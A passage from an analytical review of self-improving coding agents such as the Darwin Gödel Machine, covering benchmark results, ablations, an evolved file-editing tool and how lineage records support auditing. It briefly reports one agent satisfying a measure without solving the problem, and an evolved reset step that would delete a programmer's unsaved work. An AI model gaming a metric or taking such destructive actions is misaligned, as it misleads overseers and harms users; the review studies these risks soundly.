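R is the best agent, but Q is more likely to be the next parent because the system has explored it less. Even P has a reasonable chance.

The agents could not change this formula, the archive, the o1 step or the benchmark. The language model inside them also stayed fixed, so any gain had to come from changes to their tools, instructions and order of work.

The o1 prompt includes the tests for the failed task, which are hidden from the agent, so o1 could in principle have passed on the answers through its proposals. But o1 is instructed to propose improvements that would help with any software project, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of memorised answers when they inspected the logs and code changes.

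### Scores from 2025 and a flawed benchmark

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, producing one new agent per iteration. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix problems from real Python projects without seeing the tests. Polyglot has smaller exercises in six programming languages. The best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

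They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent writes every child | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without an archive, the system hardly improved on the first agent, since one bad change held back every later agent. The second row tests self-modification directly by having the first agent make all the changes. Agents still improved considerably, but they improved more when each parent wrote its own child. The full system also produced a larger share of children that could still edit code, 51.3 percent against 32.5 percent. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The SWE-bench figures seem to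 come from single runs, so the size of the 11-point difference is uncertain.

Picking the best of many agents also favours lucky ones. On Polyglot, the winner scored 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7 percent on the whole benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14 percent on both. More than half of the gain remained on the whole benchmark, but the score on the search tasks clearly overstated it. There is no such check for the SWE-bench figure. Its 200 tasks come from only three projects, and about three quarters of them are from the web framework Django.

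Researchers have since found faults in SWE-bench Verified itself. OpenAI, which had released this selection of problems in 2024, published an audit in February 2026 and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Some of the benchmark's problems had also appeared in leading models' training data. Other versions of the benchmark have had tests that accept incorrect solutions. *UTBoost* (2025) rescored the agents on SWE-bench Lite, another selection of problems, and the top agent's score fell from 48.33 to 46.33 percent.

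These faults make the 50.0 percent hard to interpret as a measure of ability. They matter less for the comparison between the first agent and its descendants, because all of them used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and faced the same tests. A test that rejects correct solutions penalises them all. But a better scaffold might also help a model use a solution it remembers, and the scores don't distinguish that from better programming.

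### Replacing a text that occurs exactly once

The agent that Zhang and colleagues call node 24 had many successful descendants, including the best agent in the SWE-bench run. Its change concerned the file-editing tool. The first agent could alter an existing file with this tool only by writing out the whole file again, so a one-line correction in a long file gave the model hundreds of chances to damage something else. Node 24 replaced that command with one that takes an old text and a new text. With shorter error messages, its core is:

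```
occurrences = content.count(old_str)
if occurrences == 0:
    return "Error: not found"
elif occurrences > 1:
    return "Error: not unique"
else:
    write_file(path, content.replace(old_str, new_str))
```

Suppose a file contains the lines `total = 0`, `count = 0` and `total = 0`, in that order.

| Old text | Occurrences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `count = 0` | 1 | Replaced |
| `totals = 0` | 0 | Error, file unchanged |
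| `total = 0` | 2 | Error, file unchanged |
| `count = 0` and the line after it | 1 | Both lines replaced |

The last row shows how the model can change the second `total = 0` by including enough surrounding text to make the match unique.

This code is easy to understand because it has one purpose, its names describe what they hold, and it depends on nothing that happened earlier in the conversation. The agent also wrote five tests for it, covering a successful replacement, text that is missing, text that occurs several times, missing arguments and a file that doesn't exist. A reader can use the tests as a short specification, which evolved code seldom has.

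The reader can also work out consequences that the tests don't cover. The tool can no longer overwrite an existing file in one step, because the old command is gone and the command for creating files fails if the path already exists. The model would have to use the shell instead. The rule also has a small gap, because Python's `count` ignores overlapping matches and so finds `aa` only once in `aaa`, where it occurs twice. The function is interpretable by the definition used for the other cases.

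### The effect on the score

It is much harder to tell from the code how much this change helped. The function determines what happens when the model attempts a replacement, but not how often the model will attempt one or whether it will copy the old text accurately.

An earlier agent, node 6, had the same aim but scored 23.3 percent, compared with 40.5 percent for node 24. It kept the command for overwriting files and added two other ways of editing, by line number and by text fragment. Its tool grew from 155 lines to 317, while node 24's change added 30 lines. Node 6's tool also rejected a line or fragment edit if the first or last three lines of the file had changed too much, so it could reject an edit that added new lines at the top of a file. When it replaced a fragment, it replaced every occurrence.

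These differences could plausibly explain the gap, but the two scores don't prove it. The scores are consistent with 14 successes in 60 tasks and 81 in 200, so the agents probably faced different sets of tasks. The agents also had different ancestors. Node 6 modified the original editing tool, whereas node 24's line could already view selected lines and retry after a useless patch. A fair test would put both editing tools into the same agent and run it several times on the same tasks.

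Later changes can also alter what earlier code does. Zhang and colleagues print the six changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent:

| Change | What it added |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to three attempts if a patch is empty or seems to change only tests |
| 2 | Viewing selected lines of a file |
| 3 | Replacing a text that occurs exactly once |
| 4 | Summarising the conversation when it becomes too long for the model |
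| 5 | Producing several candidate patches and choosing between them |
| 6 | Showing the model its earlier attempts, and choosing by test score before asking a model to break ties |

Change 1 limited the agent to three attempts and stopped it at the first acceptable patch. Change 5 raises the target to three acceptable patches but keeps the limit of three attempts. With these default settings, the agent always makes exactly three attempts, and a single failure leaves it with fewer than three candidates. Someone who read only change 1 would think that most tasks needed one attempt. Change 5 also contains a small intron, a check inside the loop for whether there are enough patches, which the loop's own condition already tests.

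Some of the improvement may therefore come from spending more on each task. Zhang and colleagues report that their better agents cost more to run, although some expensive agents scored worse than cheaper ones. An engineer choosing between the final agent and an ancestor would want to compare them at equal cost.

The best Polyglot agent's code is clear but contains a mistake that selection missed. One change added a command to insert text at a given line, with line 1 meaning the top of the file. A later change moved the insertion point down one line but still rejected line 0, so the command could no longer insert text above the first line of a non-empty file. According to a comment in the new code, the text goes after the chosen line, but the function's description still puts it at that line. The agent had other ways to edit the top of a file, which may be why it won despite the fault.

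### The lineage as an audit record

Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic" and make the agents harder to oversee. An agent selected only for benchmark scores could also acquire security weaknesses, they warn. As precautions, they ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes and kept the archive as a traceable record of the agents' lineage. They found no harmful behaviour.

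In Avida, a lineage was a list of mutations that researchers had to interpret. Here each step comes with a written proposal, a patch and a test result, so a reviewer can check whether the patch does what the proposal requested. The patches carry identifiers calculated from the contents of each file. In the printed lineage, these identifiers show that each patch to a file starts from the exact version the previous patch produced, so a reviewer can rule out an unrecorded edit in between.

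One agent satisfied a measure without solving the underlying problem, and its code change revealed this.

Reviewers still have to check the written record against the code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* appears to print the proposals for nodes 6 and 24 under each other's headings. The mix-up is obvious from the patches, because only one of them removes the old editing command. A reader who had only the proposals would credit the worse agent with the better design.

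Changes in the lineage would also be hard to judge one at a time. The score of the best agent's line fell twice, at iterations 4 and 56, before later changes raised it above all its predecessors. An engineer could test whether the changes behind these dips mattered by undoing them in the finished agent, as Lenski and colleagues did in Avida, though later edits to the same file could make that difficult.

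Line numbers in the printed patches also give a rough measure of how much the code grew. The agent's main file went from 203 lines to 276, then 317, then 347. The editing tool grew from 155 lines to 242, and the file that communicates with the language model gained 77 lines. These counts leave out the new tests. Scores rose too, so the growth isn't bloat in the strict sense, and one engineer can still easily review an agent of this size. But all six changes made the agent longer, and the fitness function didn't reward shorter code. Six changes are too few to show whether the code would eventually become unreadable.

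The agents' code is also harder to understand than its length suggests, because their instructions to the language model are part of the program. A sentence asking for "a different approach" is easy to read, but nobody can calculate from it what the model will do.

### Moving a whole agent to another model or benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improvements depended on the conditions of the search by giving the evolved agents different language models and tasks without changing their code.

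| Evolved on | Tested on | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
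| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench transferred well to another model and another benchmark. It performed better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model used during its evolution, while the initial agent gained nothing from the newer model. On Polyglot, it scored close to the 30.7 percent achieved by the agent evolved on that benchmark. Its own evolution included no Polyglot tasks, so this result is good evidence that at least some of its tools are useful for programming in general.

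The agent evolved on Polyglot is weaker evidence that the improvements carry over to other models. Its advantage with the two Claude models was little more than one percentage point, and the first agent scored higher with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than the evolved agent did with o3-mini after 80 iterations. It seems likely that much of what evolved on Polyglot made up for weaknesses of o3-mini, although Zhang and colleagues take these results too as evidence that the improvements carry over. An agent they evolved on Python exercises alone did about as well in the other languages as one evolved on all the languages.

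All of these tests moved a complete agent with its tools and instructions, and none extracted a single routine for use in another program. A whole agent is easier to move because all it needs from outside is a language model, a copy of some software and a description of the task. The replacement command would probably also be easy to extract, since it needs little more than functions for reading and writing a file, but the transfer scores don't measure this.

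They also do not test safety outside the benchmark. Before each new attempt, the best SWE-bench agent resets the software to the version it started from. In the benchmark this discards only the agent's previous attempt, but in a programmer's working folder it would presumably also delete any changes the programmer had not yet saved in the project's history. Every benchmark task starts from a clean copy, so the problem would not affect any score. Zhang and colleagues did not use their agents in real projects. Anyone who did would need to give the agent a separate copy of the project or rewrite the reset step.

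### Choosing parents by their descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, kept the basic idea of agents that edit their own code but changed how the system chooses parents. They had found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. Their system instead estimates the value of a whole branch of the family tree by dividing the number of tasks that an agent and all its descendants passed by the number they attempted.

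| Agent | Its own result | Its two children | Whole branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 | 10 and 12 of 60 | 52 of 180 (29%) |
| B | 24 of 60 | 36 and 33 of 60 | 93 of 180 (52%) |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would favor A as a parent, because both agents have two children and A has the higher score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B, but its choice is partly random, especially early in the search. It can also stop testing an unpromising agent after a few tasks.

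On SWE-bench Verified, its best agent scored 56.67 percent, against 53.33 percent for the better of two earlier self-improving systems, and the search used less than half as much computing time. If the scores come from 60 tasks, as the percentages suggest, the lead is only two tasks, so the saving in time is the more convincing result. On SWE-bench Lite, with GPT-5 as its model, the agent matched the best officially checked human-designed agents. Agents built by other agents do not yet typically perform this well. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) tested language models on developing agents for given tasks, and only 5 of 39 configurations beat the average of human-built agents for the same tasks.

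A change can be valuable even if the agent containing it scores badly, so a reviewer who pruned an archive by score alone might delete the ancestor of the best later agents. The reviewer can use the branch score to decide which ancestor to study, but not to identify which of its features helped.

### Editing the process of improvement

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent could get better at carrying out o1's proposals but could not change how o1 came up with them. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) write in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* that a later system, Hyperagents, made the modification procedure itself editable. Their own system is similar. A task agent edits a program that learns to solve numerical optimisation problems, and a hyper agent edits both the task agent's instructions and its own.

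Yu and colleagues explain the outcome by tracing the family tree of one run. At step 4, the hyper agent told the task agent to replace the basic optimiser and make bigger structural changes, and the score rose from 0.877 to 0.920. After disappointing results from some later versions, it banned minor edits and tried to define what would count as a new design. The largest late gain came at step 63, when the score rose from 0.918 to 0.971. Beforehand, the hyper agent had told itself to inspect earlier patches systematically, then told the task agent to combine the optimiser with local search and account for how far the optimisation had progressed.

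This account is easy to follow, but it doesn't establish what caused the gain, because the hyper agent's instructions, the task agent's instructions and the optimiser all changed together at step 63. An engineer could disable the local search and measure the loss, as in a knockout. Testing whether the new instruction to inspect patches mattered would be much harder. A language model can produce different code each time, so the engineer would have to repeat the step many times with and without the instruction.

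An editable procedure also makes auditing harder. A reviewer can read a fixed o1 prompt once and know what every proposal was supposed to achieve, but if an agent can rewrite that prompt, the reviewer has to track changes to both the code and the instructions that led to it.

### Tools written during the task

*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) skips the long search and instead prompts an agent to write its own tools while it works on a problem, so only the tools available for that task change. On 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, it solved five more (8.3 percentage points) than the best of three earlier self-evolving agents. Those agents had needed more than 500 hours of evolution beforehand.

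This result weakens the case for evolving a scaffold, at least with a model that can write a suitable tool when it needs one. Writing tools during a task also changes what engineers have to review. They can read and test the Darwin Gödel Machine's finished agent before anyone uses it, but a tool written during a task runs before anyone has reviewed it. Engineers could instead check the patch the agent finally submits, which is ordinary code and usually matters most. The patch would not show everything a temporary tool did, so the agent still needs an isolated environment and a log.

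*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) compares its own system, ELITE, with the Darwin and Huxley machines under more equal conditions. All three start from the same scaffold with the same language model, and each has three independent runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. After evolution, the researchers freeze the agents and test them on two further benchmarks. They report success rates, the number of tests, the rate of self-modification, computing time, language-model usage and cost. They could also count the lines in each generation with almost no extra work. Measuring clarity would take more effort. For example, they could give programmers an early and a late agent and ask them to predict what each will do, as Fry and colleagues did with GenProg's patches.
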